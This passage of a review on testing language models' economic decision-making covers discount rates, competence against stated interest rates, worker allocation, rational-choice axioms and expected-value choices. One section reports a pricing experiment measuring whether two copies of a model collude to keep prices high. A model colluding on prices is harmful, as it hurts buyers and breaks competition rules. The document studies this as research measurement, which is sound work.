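A high implied rate could also come from a calculation error that the waiting test misses. Suppose a model intends to discount by 5% a year but applies the 5% to each month. It then values $1,000 due in a month at $952 instead of $996, which implies an annual rate of 80%. Its valuations still fall with delay and never reach zero, so it meets both criteria. A researcher would therefore describe it as impatient.

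### Stating the interest rate in the prompt

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, designed a test that would catch this error. They argue that the waiting test checks consistency more than ability. In their main experiment, a model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger amount in one month, six months, one year or five years. For the competence test, they add a sentence telling the model that the user wants decisions consistent with a particular continuously compounded annual interest rate. Each question then has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's patience or on the market.

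With continuous compounding, interest starts to earn interest immediately. At a rate *r*, $100 grows over *T* years to

100 × *e*^(*rT*)

so at 5%, $100 now equals $105.13 in a year. The model should refuse $105 in a year and accept $106.

Fish and colleagues tested every whole-number rate from 1% to 20%. For each rate and delay, they chose the four test amounts closest to the correct switching point, usually two below it and two above. A model that always waits or never waits would therefore score about 50%.

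The longer delays also test whether a model compounds correctly. At 10% interest, compounded continuously, $100 now is worth $164.87 in five years, and the test amounts are $163, $164, $165 and $166. A model that compounded only once a year would put the switching point at $161.05, so it would accept all four amounts when it should reject $163 and $164.

The table shows the share of correct answers on this test and the interest rates that best fit each model's choices in the main experiment, where the prompt stated no rate.

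| Model | Correct with a stated rate | Fitted rate, all delays | Fitted rate, 1 month | Fitted rate, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 99% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 5.5% | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 99% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 100% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
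| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 7.4% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
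| Grok 3 Beta | 97% | 5.9% | 8.4% | 5.6% |

All 15 models tested scored at least 94%, even though the questions were close to the switching point, where small errors matter most. The models date from May 2024 to November 2025, so leading models could already apply a known interest rate easily before the current generation. The test does not measure how a model chooses a rate when none is given.

The fitted rates are far below the 172% in the waiting-game example. For 14 of the 16 models, the overall rate is between 3.8% and 7.5%, roughly what a saver or investor might hope to earn, as we would expect if the market-rate objection is right. A model choosing for a user may recommend waiting whenever the offer beats a typical return, in which case the fitted rate measures the model's assumption about returns and not its patience. Researchers could test this by stating the interest rate banks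 currently pay, without telling the model to follow it, and checking whether the fitted rate moves with it.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest fitted rate for a one-month wait, at 24.8%. It answered essentially every question correctly when the prompt stated a rate, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the result. In one reply, it chose $100 now over $105 in a month. The reply described 5% in a month as a very high annualised return, but gave two reasons for taking the money now: the payer might default, and an extra $5 did not make up for the trouble of waiting.

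Over one month, a small amount of money makes a large difference to the annual rate. Gemini's rate of 24.8% corresponds to about $2.09 for a one-month wait, and GPT-5's rate of 5.4% to about $0.45. If a chooser followed a market rate of 5% but also required a flat $1.50 for the inconvenience of any wait, its fitted rate would be about 23% for one month, 6.4% for one year and 5.2% for five years. This pattern looks like hyperbolic discounting, although the chooser's discount rate never changes. Fish and colleagues mention both a fixed cost of waiting and hyperbolic discounting as possible reasons many models had their highest rates at one month.

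They also checked whether irrelevant details in the prompt changed the fitted rate. They gave the user one of 36 names, taken from a well-known study of hiring discrimination, and repeated the one-year choices with six models. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in fitted rates, and the names had no significant effect overall.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was a partial exception. Its average rate was 13.0% for names typical of women and 12.3% for names typical of men, a difference of about 80 cents on $100 over a year. Fish and colleagues report this as a gender bias, but they compared rates by both gender and race for each of six models. If those 12 comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result even if names had no effect.

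A prompt can also describe an attitude to time without giving a number. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, report that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later options when told to be future-oriented. This shows that the models can follow the general direction of an instruction. But such an instruction is a weaker test of ability than a stated interest rate, because no single choice can be marked wrong.

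### Refusing money for no wait

A dominance check for time can offer money for no wait, so it needs no interest rate. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) included such offers in *Cash or Comfort?*, where they asked six models to act as a user's assistant. In one scenario, the user has just arrived at an appointment and can get money back for agreeing to a delay. In the others, the user can earn money by walking further, going hungry for longer or accepting a painful shock.

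All six models rejected or undervalued free money in at least one of the four scenarios. Some refused €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, the models often answered that the offer seemed suspicious.

If that explanation is right, the models understood the amounts but didn't believe the offer. People are also wary of offers that seem too good. But the models gave their reasons only when asked a follow-up question, so they may have made them up afterwards. Researchers could test the explanation by stating that the offer is genuine and has no hidden conditions. A model that then accepts probably distrusted the original offer, while one that still refuses more likely has some other problem.

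Other failures in the experiment are harder to explain by suspicion. Some models tended to reject rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting amounts just below them. DeepSeek-V3 did this most noticeably in the waiting scenario, and Llama 3.3 70B in the hunger scenario.

Cedro and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's acceptances to estimate the price of an hour's wait, which ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This method can produce a plausible price at 60 minutes even for a model that refuses free money when there is no wait, so a researcher who looked only at the price would miss the problem. The prices also depended on wording that should not matter much. When the user asked for help in the first person, Claude's price fell to €6.74 and GPT-4o's fell from €5.32 to €2.49. Llama's price was €0.96 in English but above €1,000 in Chinese.

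### Patience in a job search

Cook and colleagues estimated patience from a longer decision. In their job-search task, an unemployed worker gets a wage offer each day. A worker who accepts earns that wage permanently, and one who refuses gets an unemployment benefit for the day and another offer the next. The worker also has a fixed chance of dying each day. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts can reveal its discount factor, β, the value today of a dollar tomorrow.

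Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and each offer is equally likely to be $100 or $200. Accepting $100 is worth 100/(1 − β) in total. Refusing it is worth $50 today plus β times the average value of tomorrow's offer, which is 150/(1 − β). The two are equal when β is 0.5, so a worker with a higher β should refuse $100 and wait for $200.

The researchers used two checks. A model should never accept a wage below the benefit, because it could keep the benefit and lose nothing, however impatient it is. It should also have a clear switching point between the wages it refuses and those it accepts. To allow for occasional errors, they required three things of the second check:

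- A switching point had to explain the answers better than a constant rate of acceptance.
- The model had to accept more often above the switching point than below it.
- Errors had to make up less than half of the answers on each side.

Nearly all the models accepted some wages below the benefit. The largest model in this task, Gemma 3, had a clear switching point in almost every case, while the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost anything. Phi 4 did better than the two versions of it that Microsoft had trained for reasoning. Even when a model had a clear switching point, Cook and colleagues sometimes could not find any β that matched it, often because the model switched at a wage below the benefit.

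When Cook and colleagues could estimate β, the averages mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8, a dollar is worth 80 cents if it arrives tomorrow and only 21 cents if it arrives in a week. They say these values don't match traditional estimates for people.

The estimated discount factors (β) may not measure patience, because the prompt instructed the model to maximise its lifetime income. Under that instruction, a dislike of waiting is irrelevant, and the only reason to discount tomorrow's wage is the chance of dying first. If that chance were 1% a day, the correct β would be 0.99. A much lower β therefore suggests that the model did not follow the instruction or could not work out how to.

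Two other results support this interpretation. A worker who is more likely to die soon should settle for a lower wage, but a higher chance of death did not significantly lower the switching point for any of the eight models. The expected effect may have been small, depending on how much that chance varied. β also changed with the description of the task. Presenting it as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised β by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Many of the models had recognised the job-search version as a textbook problem, so some of this difference may come from what they had learned about the textbook solution.

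### Deadlines and preferences inside a model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it favours the short or the long term. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small Alibaba model, but also tested how other models behaved.

Qwen3-4B first answered a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller amount now and a larger amount later. Its answers implied a discount rate, *k*, of 0.0025 per day, compared with 0.013 for people. By the hyperbolic formula, $100 in 30 days is worth about $93 now to the model and $72 to a typical person. The model's answers were 89% consistent with a single discount rate, so a researcher could easily have concluded that it was patient.

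The researchers then varied the later amount in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched. When Qwen3-4B answered directly, it switched in 26 of the 27 questions, but its median *k* was 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire's estimate. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it switched in only 10. In one of the other 17, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and in the same series of questions it gave possible inflation as a reason. The questionnaire could not reveal these refusals because it had not offered such large rewards.

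A larger model, Qwen3-8B, made the opposite mistake when prompted to play a person with a heroin addiction. It chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, explaining that the delay might help with impulse control. Researchers could add a simple dominance check to any waiting game by offering a choice between equal amounts on different dates.

In another of the study's tests, the model chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one, two or five years. With those deadlines, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so the correct choice did not depend on patience.

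Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the money that would arrive too late about half the time. It nearly always chose whichever option the prompt listed first, so the near-even split isn't evidence of indifference. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it chose the same payment in at most 6% of cases. Without a deadline, it did so 92% of the time, so it would have passed a consistency check on those prompts.

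Of the 30 models tested, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly in 95–100% of cases. The smaller Claude models appeared to follow a simple cutoff, which failed at longer horizons.

Several methods pointed to the same group of layers, in the upper half of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, as the source of its short-term or long-term choices. The researchers could change those choices by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. At the most effective setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. But because the model could not use a deadline correctly, the added pattern may have made it favour long-term language without changing how much it valued a delayed payment. Repeating the experiment on a model that passes the deadline test would help to distinguish a change in language from a change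 in valuation.

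## Ability and consistency are different things to test

Fish and colleagues object in a footnote that the waiting test measures consistency more than ability. An ability test compares a model's answers with correct ones, while a consistency test compares the answers with each other, so a model can pass a consistency test without getting any answer right.

The objection is largely right about the waiting game. Ross and colleagues required a model to value $1,000 less as the delay grew, and any steady decline satisfies this, whether the model discounts by 5% a year or 5% a day. Their other condition, that the model prefer some money to none, does test ability, but it is very easy to meet.

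The objection applies more strongly to the gambling game. A model passes the one-switch test if some valuation of the gamble fits all seven of its choices, even if that valuation is far from correct. Seven of the nine models failed, which shows that their choices were inconsistent. Neither their failures nor the passes by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo show whether a model could work out what a gamble was worth, because only the ultimatum test checks a calculation.

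The waiting test also misses much inconsistency because it uses only the majority choice for each question. Suppose a model takes the immediate money 60% of the time above a certain amount and 40% of the time below it. Its majority choices switch clearly at that amount, and it passes if the switching point falls as the delay grows, even though 40% of its answers go against the majority.

### How the two come apart

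Suppose a user asks a model to make decisions using a 10% interest rate, compounded continuously, and the model uses simple interest instead. It then treats $100 now as equal to $150 in five years, when the correct figure is $164.87. If it refuses $149 and accepts $151 every time, it will pass any consistency test. A researcher who didn't know about the 10% instruction would fit a continuously compounded rate of 8.1% and have no reason to doubt it, because that rate would fit the choices perfectly.

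The opposite case is a model that calculates correctly and still gives different answers to the same question. In the reply described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro Preview noted the high return on waiting but still took $100 now over $105 in a month. It chose to wait in the other 19 of the 20 trials.

If a model makes the same error consistently, the fitted preference parameter will be precise but won't measure the model's preferences. Erratic choices instead make the parameter an average that may not describe any of the model's actual decisions.

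### Three scores for one task

Fish and colleagues therefore report three scores for each litmus test, their term for a task in which a model must trade one goal off against another. The litmus score measures the model's tendency, such as the interest rate that best fits its choices. The reliability score measures how closely the choices fit one consistent tendency, whatever it is. The competency score measures how well the model performs the same task, or a very similar one, when the prompt tells it exactly what to maximise.

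For the choice between $100 now and more money later, they calculate reliability from how often the model waits at each amount. They compare this with a chooser who follows a single interest rate, and who therefore never waits below the switching point and always waits above it. The score is 1 minus the average difference between the two, using whichever rate makes the difference smallest. Take a one-year wait, with offers from $101 to $120. If a model never waits for less than $104, always waits for more than $108 and waits half the time in between, its reliability is

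1 − (0.5 × 4) / 19 ≈ 0.89

A model that chose at random would score 0.5. The score also depends on the range of offers. The offers for the five-year wait run from $111 to $250, so the same $4 of indecision would give a reliability of 0.99.

A model that always waits gets a perfect reliability score and a fitted rate below 1%, so it looks extremely patient. But it would get only about half of the competency questions right.

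Competency questions need a stated goal. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024), a large set of multiple-choice questions on economic reasoning, includes a question in which one job pays $82,500 and another pays $75,000 with a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus. The model must choose the job with the higher expected salary. Given that goal, the second job is the one right answer, because its salary averages $85,000.

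In the other, a company must choose between two drugs. Drug X has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and a 65% chance of making 500 worse. Drug Y has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 and a 50% chance of making 1,000 worse. The question is what the company should do. Drug X does better on average, but someone who cared most about the chance of doing any good could reasonably choose Drug Y. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume risk neutrality where the axioms of rational choice don't settle the answer. They chose it as an easily understood reference point and don't claim it is always right. A "wrong" answer to the drug question may therefore express a preference, and a competence test should avoid confusing preferences with mistakes.

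### Dividing work among four workers

Fish and colleagues' main test of competing goals puts the model in charge of four workers for 30 periods. In each period, the model gives every worker one of four tasks. A worker's pay depends only on the size of the task. The company's revenue from a task is its size multiplied by the worker's productivity, which is 1, 7, 13 or 19. The prompt doesn't state these productivities, but the model can work them out from the earnings reported after each period.

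In a typical period the tasks might have sizes of 15, 35, 65 and 125. The company earns most if the most productive worker gets the largest task, the next most productive gets the next largest, and so on:

15 × 1 + 35 × 7 + 65 × 13 + 125 × 19 = 3,480

If the model did this every time, the most productive worker would earn about eight times as much as the least productive. If it divided the large tasks so that everyone earned the same in total, revenue would average 2,400 per period, about 31% less. The prompt includes instructions to maximise revenue and to minimise differences in pay, but doesn't specify how much each goal matters. A litmus score of 0 means the outcome matches the equal-pay solution, and a score of 1 means it matches the solution with the most revenue.

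To measure competency, the researchers ran each of their 18 versions of the task twice more, once telling the model only to maximise revenue and once telling it only to pay the workers equally. The revenue score is the revenue achieved as a share of the highest possible revenue. The equality score is 1 minus the ratio of the pay gap between the best-paid and worst-paid workers to the largest possible gap. The competency score is the average of the two.

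These scores should be compared with what random assignment would achieve. If the model assigned tasks at random, every worker's tasks would average 60, so revenue would average 2,400, or 69% of the maximum. Over 30 periods, chance differences in pay would be about a fifth of the largest possible gap, giving an equality score of about 0.80. A model with no ability would therefore have a competency score of about 0.75.

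Random assignment would also do well on reliability, which in this task is 1 minus the standard deviation of the litmus scores. It yields about the same revenue as equal pay, so its litmus score would be below 0.1 in most of the 18 runs, and its reliability would be about 0.92. A researcher without a competency score would conclude that the model had a strong and stable preference for equality. Claude 4 Sonnet had a litmus score of 0.06 and a reliability of 0.92. The main reason to believe that it was pursuing equality is its competency score of 0.98.

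The table shows results for all 16 models. The first column of numbers is each model's reliability score on the choice between money now and money later. The competency scores for that choice are in the previous section.

| Model | Reliability, money now or later | Litmus score, revenue or equal pay | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
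| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
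| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| o4-mini | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Every model had a competency score above 0.90 except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did no better than chance. For comparison, a simple program that assigned workers at random for five periods to learn their productivities, and then assigned them in the best way, achieved 94% of the maximum revenue. Another that gave the largest tasks to whoever had earned least so far scored 97% on equality. Most of the models did about as well as these programs or slightly better.

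Averaging the scores for the two goals can hide a failure at one of them. A model that maximised revenue perfectly but was no better than chance at equalising pay would still score about 0.90. It might favour revenue in the main task because it couldn't work out how to equalise pay. Reporting the two scores separately would make the failure visible.

Claude 4.1 Opus, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 were competent but inconsistent. Every run of Claude 4.1 Opus had a litmus score either below 0.4 or above 0.8. It leaned towards equal pay in most runs and put revenue first in a few, so its average of 0.19 should not be read as a mild compromise in favour of equality. Its reliability of 0.65 is also worse than it sounds, because the standard deviation of its scores was 0.35, close to the maximum of about 0.39 that is possible with an average of 0.19.

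The same arithmetic makes models with extreme tendencies look more reliable. GPT-4.1 chose equality in almost every run, so its average was 0.00 and its scores had almost no room to vary. GPT-5's average was less extreme, which may explain some of the difference in reliability between the two models.

Newer models generally had higher competency scores than older ones from the same company. In the choice between money now and later, newer models were also more reliable, and release date explained about half of the variation in reliability between models. The task with four workers showed no such simple pattern. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the competency score of OpenAI's models rose from 0.95 to 0.98, but their reliability fell from 0.99 to 0.77. A researcher therefore can't assume that a more capable model has more consistent preferences.

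Researchers can also measure competency without extra runs. Fish and colleagues checked how far each outcome in the main task was from the best available compromises, where more revenue would require less equal pay. A model far from all of them could have improved on one goal without losing on the other, so it is falling short whichever goal it prefers. This measure agreed closely with the one-goal scores (*R*² = 0.87). Its advantage is that it tests the model on the problem the researcher wants to interpret, since a model might pursue each goal well alone and still combine them badly.

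### Finding the best price alone

The same three scores apply when two models compete. In Fish and colleagues' pricing task, two copies of a model sell similar products for 300 periods, each prompted to maximise its own profit. After each period, each copy sees its own sales and profit and its competitor's price. If both keep prices high instead of undercutting each other, an economist may call this collusion.

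With a production cost of $1, the competitive price in this market is about $1.47, and the collusive price, which maximises the two sellers' combined profit, is about $1.92. The litmus score is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the collusive price. But a model that stopped experimenting too early and happened to settle at $1.70 would score about 0.5, although it might have failed to discover that a lower price earned more.

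The researchers therefore removed the competitor and ran the task again. The best price for a single seller is about $1.80, and a model passed if its price stayed within 5% of that for most of the last 100 periods. Three of the same researchers had used this test in an earlier study of collusion to decide which models to study.

| Model | Litmus score | Solo runs passed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
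| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 3 of 3 | 0.72 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 3 of 3 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 2 of 3 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0 of 3 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 3 of 3 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 3 of 3 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 3 of 3 | 0.94 |

When they face competitors, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both set prices about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the collusive one, and both have a reliability of 0.82. But GPT-4.1 found the best price in all three solo runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in none, so only GPT-4.1's prices are reasonable evidence of a tendency to collude.

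Three runs are a small sample, however, and a model that succeeds half the time would fail all three one time in eight. The pass mark is also strict. A seller who charged 6% too little would fail, despite losing only about 3% of its profit. In a separate pricing task with one product and steadily changing demand, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 87.5% of the maximum profit, close to GPT-5's 88.6%. Gemini may have failed the solo test because it kept experimenting or settled on a price slightly away from the best one, which would be a much smaller failing than being unable to set prices.

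A model that passes a pricing test as a single seller could still be too slow to price well against a competitor. The single seller's best price stays the same, but the best reply to a competitor changes whenever the competitor changes its price.

### Testing the axioms of rational choice

Economists test consistency more thoroughly by checking whether choices obey the axioms of rational choice. Buchanan and Foster turned six of these axioms into scores between 0 and 1 and applied them to twelve models choosing between investments. Each model answered with a single letter, without writing its reasoning. The researchers could read the probability of each letter directly for models with downloadable weights, and they estimated it for the others, usually from repeated answers.

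| Axiom | What it requires in this task | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the letters offered | 0.76–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | It chooses equally often between two identical investments | 0.00–0.84 |
| Monotonicity | It favours an investment with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | 0.86–1.00 |
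| Continuity | As an investment gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model's preference crosses over at some point | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third investment doesn't change the odds between the first two | 0.12–0.92 |

The perfect scores on monotonicity are a little easier to achieve than they look, because the model only has to give the better investment the higher probability. Choosing it 51% of the time is enough. Buchanan and Foster also presented each pair in both orders and cancelled out the effect of position before scoring most of the axioms. Transitivity is more demanding, since a model that decided each pair by coin flip would score about 0.5. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku scored below 0.95.

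The low scores on reflexivity come from models choosing by position. When the two investments were identical, six models did so almost entirely and scored below 0.01, and three others scored below 0.10. Choosing by position doesn't reduce the payoff here, because both options are the same investment. A model that calculated every value perfectly and broke ties by taking the first option would score 0, so a low score is not evidence of poor calculation.

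Position affected choices more when neither investment was clearly better. Buchanan and Foster counted how often each of the seven downloadable models chose the same position after the two investments swapped places. This never happened when one investment was better in both respects. It happened in 14% of cases when one had the higher return and the other the lower risk, and in 42% when the two were about equally valuable to the model.

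Asking four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before choosing didn't reduce their position bias. Llama 3.1 8B had favored the option listed first as if its expected return were about 4.5 percentage points higher, and written reasoning raised that figure to about 14. In Qwen3 8B, the bias switched from the first position to the second and grew stronger.

The score for irrelevant alternatives measures how much the odds of choosing one option over another change when a third is added to the menu. If a model chooses A four times as often as B, but only twice as often once C is on the menu, the odds have changed by a factor of 2 and the score is 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67. Gemma 4's average of 0.12 corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15. After such a change, a model can still choose A more often than B, so it can rank investments consistently even though the strength of its preferences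 depends on the menu.

### Why a coherent model can still be wrong

Any rule that gives each investment a fixed score will produce transitive choices, because numbers can always be put in order. The rule can be a sensible one, an eccentric one or a misreading. Buchanan and Foster describe the models' choices with the formula

value = μ − *b*(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and *b* measures risk aversion. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to follow this formula, one with *b* at 0.0001 and the other at 0.0045. When they estimated *b* from the trained models' choices, they got 0.000087 and 0.00456, so the estimation method works well when a model really does follow the formula.

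Both versions scored 1.00 on monotonicity and at least 0.95 on transitivity, but they would often make opposite choices. Offered a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 45%, the nearly risk-neutral version should take the 12% return and the more cautious version the 6% return. Neither choice is a mistake, because the axioms allow both attitudes to risk.

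A model can also satisfy the axioms while making mistakes. Suppose a model has a low *b* but treats every standard deviation as twice its real size. It still favours higher returns and lower risks, its rankings are transitive, and its preferences change smoothly. But because the formula squares the standard deviation, the fitted *b* is nearly four times too high. The most risk-averse of the twelve models had an estimated *b* about 3.7 times that of the least risk-averse one, so an error of this size could account for the entire difference. There is no evidence that any of the models made this error, but the axiom scores could not have detected it.

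A competency score would help to tell the two apart. Researchers could give the model the formula and a value of *b* and ask it to choose the investment with the higher value, using pairs close enough that misreading a standard deviation would change the answer. They would need to run this test both with single-letter answers and with written calculations, because a model might well apply the formula correctly in writing and still misjudge the same investments when it has to answer at once, which is how Buchanan and Foster measured its preferences.

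## Do current models still miscalculate, or do they calculate and choose otherwise?

The models that failed the tests of Ross and colleagues date from 2023 and early 2024. The leading models of 2026 rarely get a simple expected value wrong. When they choose the option that is worth less on average, they have usually worked out the values and then given another reason for their choice. The most detailed evidence comes from a November 2026 study by Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

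### A coin flip for 20 tokens

The basic gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing with even odds, for an expected value of 10 tokens. The alternative is a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. For OpenAI's full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6.

The last figure counts as neutral even though it is below 10. When the sure amount is exactly 10 tokens, the two options are worth the same. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie gambles at 9 and switches to the sure amount at 10, so its certainty equivalent is about 9.5. If it gambled in a tie, the figure would be about 10.5.

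Models seem to break ties in favor of the safe option. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave GPT-4o and o3 problems in which every option had the same expected value, and both models chose the risk-free option every time. Tie-breaking could also explain GPT-4.1 mini's certainty equivalent of 10.02, which Mikaelson and colleagues describe as risk seeking, because a risk-neutral model that split its ties evenly would get the same value.

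Random errors are unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's 7.57, because they would push the estimate towards 10, the middle of this list. Either GPT-4.1 valued certainty, or it favoured the sure option when it hadn't worked out what the gamble was worth.

Two comparisons point towards miscalculation in older OpenAI models. Their choices came closer to risk-neutral when they wrote out their reasoning, and also when a single prompt showed all eleven sure amounts. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both conditions make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the sure amount.

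This is plausible for written reasoning but less plausible for the list, because a prompt with a single sure amount already contains every number the calculation needs. The list adds a middle value, which happens to be the expected value. The older models' answers may have shifted towards it, as those of Shubatt and Yang's subjects did.

### What the models wrote when they chose the lower value

Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, mostly on gambles set in stories. In one, the model manages a teachers' pension fund and chooses between an investment with a steady return and one that is equally likely to return 12% or 2% a year for a decade. Other stories involve medical treatments, drought-resistant crops or an AI system's own computing power.

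The researchers collected all 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. Two language models from other developers classified the written replies. These judges saw the question, the choice and the correct expected values, but not which model had written the reply. The researchers kept only the classifications on which the judges agreed substantially, and a third model settled most of the remaining disagreements.

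Eleven of the 14 models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these choices. GPT-5.6 did so in 62%, GPT-4o in 52% and Llama 3.3 in 31%. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's departures from expected value, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%.

The older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2) departed from expected value mainly because of the story, which they put ahead of the numbers more often than any of the newer models did. Newer models often ignored the story. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% with GPT-4o to 93% with GPT-5.6. The researchers conclude that newer models are more consistent because they act on the calculation, which older models could already do.

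A model may be able to calculate a gamble's value when it writes out its reasoning and still not do so when it has to answer immediately. This could explain why written reasoning brought older models closer to neutral even if they could already calculate. The analysis of replies would not show this difference, because it covers only answers with a written explanation, while half of the conditions in the token experiment asked for an answer alone.

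The two findings also cover different models. The token experiment across generations used only OpenAI models. In the analysis of replies, GPT-4o was the older OpenAI model, and its replies included an expected value in only about half of its departures. Older OpenAI models may therefore be cautious partly because they fail to calculate, but this explanation is much weaker for Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

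A correct expected value in a reply is good evidence that the model can calculate it, whatever caused its choice. But a reply without a number doesn't prove that the model failed to calculate. In one such reply, GPT-5.6 acknowledged that the riskier pension fund had higher expected returns but chose the safer fund, citing the possible losses to teachers. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a stated reason doesn't prove what caused the choice.

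The researchers' first check for miscalculation also marked some good answers as wrong. It expected 7% for the riskier pension fund, the average of 12% and 2%. GPT-5.6 sometimes calculated the average value of each dollar after ten years instead:

0.5 × 1.12^10 + 0.5 × 1.02^10 ≈ 2.16

In 82 replies, a model used a calculation suited to the subject, and the researchers counted these separately. The calculation used can change which choice is correct. Growing a dollar to $2.16 in ten years takes a steady return of 8.0% a year, so a model maximizing expected wealth should turn down a sure 7.5%. The study would count turning it down as a departure from expected value.

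### Gambles that need more arithmetic

All of these gambles have even odds, so the expected value is halfway between the two outcomes. A model that ignored the probabilities and averaged the outcomes would get every one right. The low rate of miscalculation therefore shows little about gambles with a 10% or 34% chance of winning.

Two of Claude Opus 5's replies about the pension fund show that a current model can still make mistakes in a longer calculation. The safe fund returned 5% in both cases. In one reply, the model chose the safe fund, saying that an investor with an *r* of about 5 would prefer it, where *r* is the risk-aversion parameter that economists estimate from price lists. In the other, it chose the riskier fund and claimed that this fund was worth a steady 5.9% even to an investor with an *r* of 10.

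The two answers can't both be right, because a more cautious investor should value the riskier fund less. Based on the ten-year outcomes, the fund is worth a steady return of about 3.7% to an investor with an *r* of 5 and about 2.8% to one with an *r* of 10. The figure of 5.9% would be correct if the gamble lasted only one year. The mistaken reply chose the option with the higher expected value, so an analysis of departures from expected value would not include it.

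Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, used gambles that do require multiplication. They gave 20 models and 360 people these three choices:

| Option A | Expected value | Option B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33.00 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

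They also presented each choice as a pair of losses, and as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. Then they compared the answers with those of an imaginary player who always maximises expected value.

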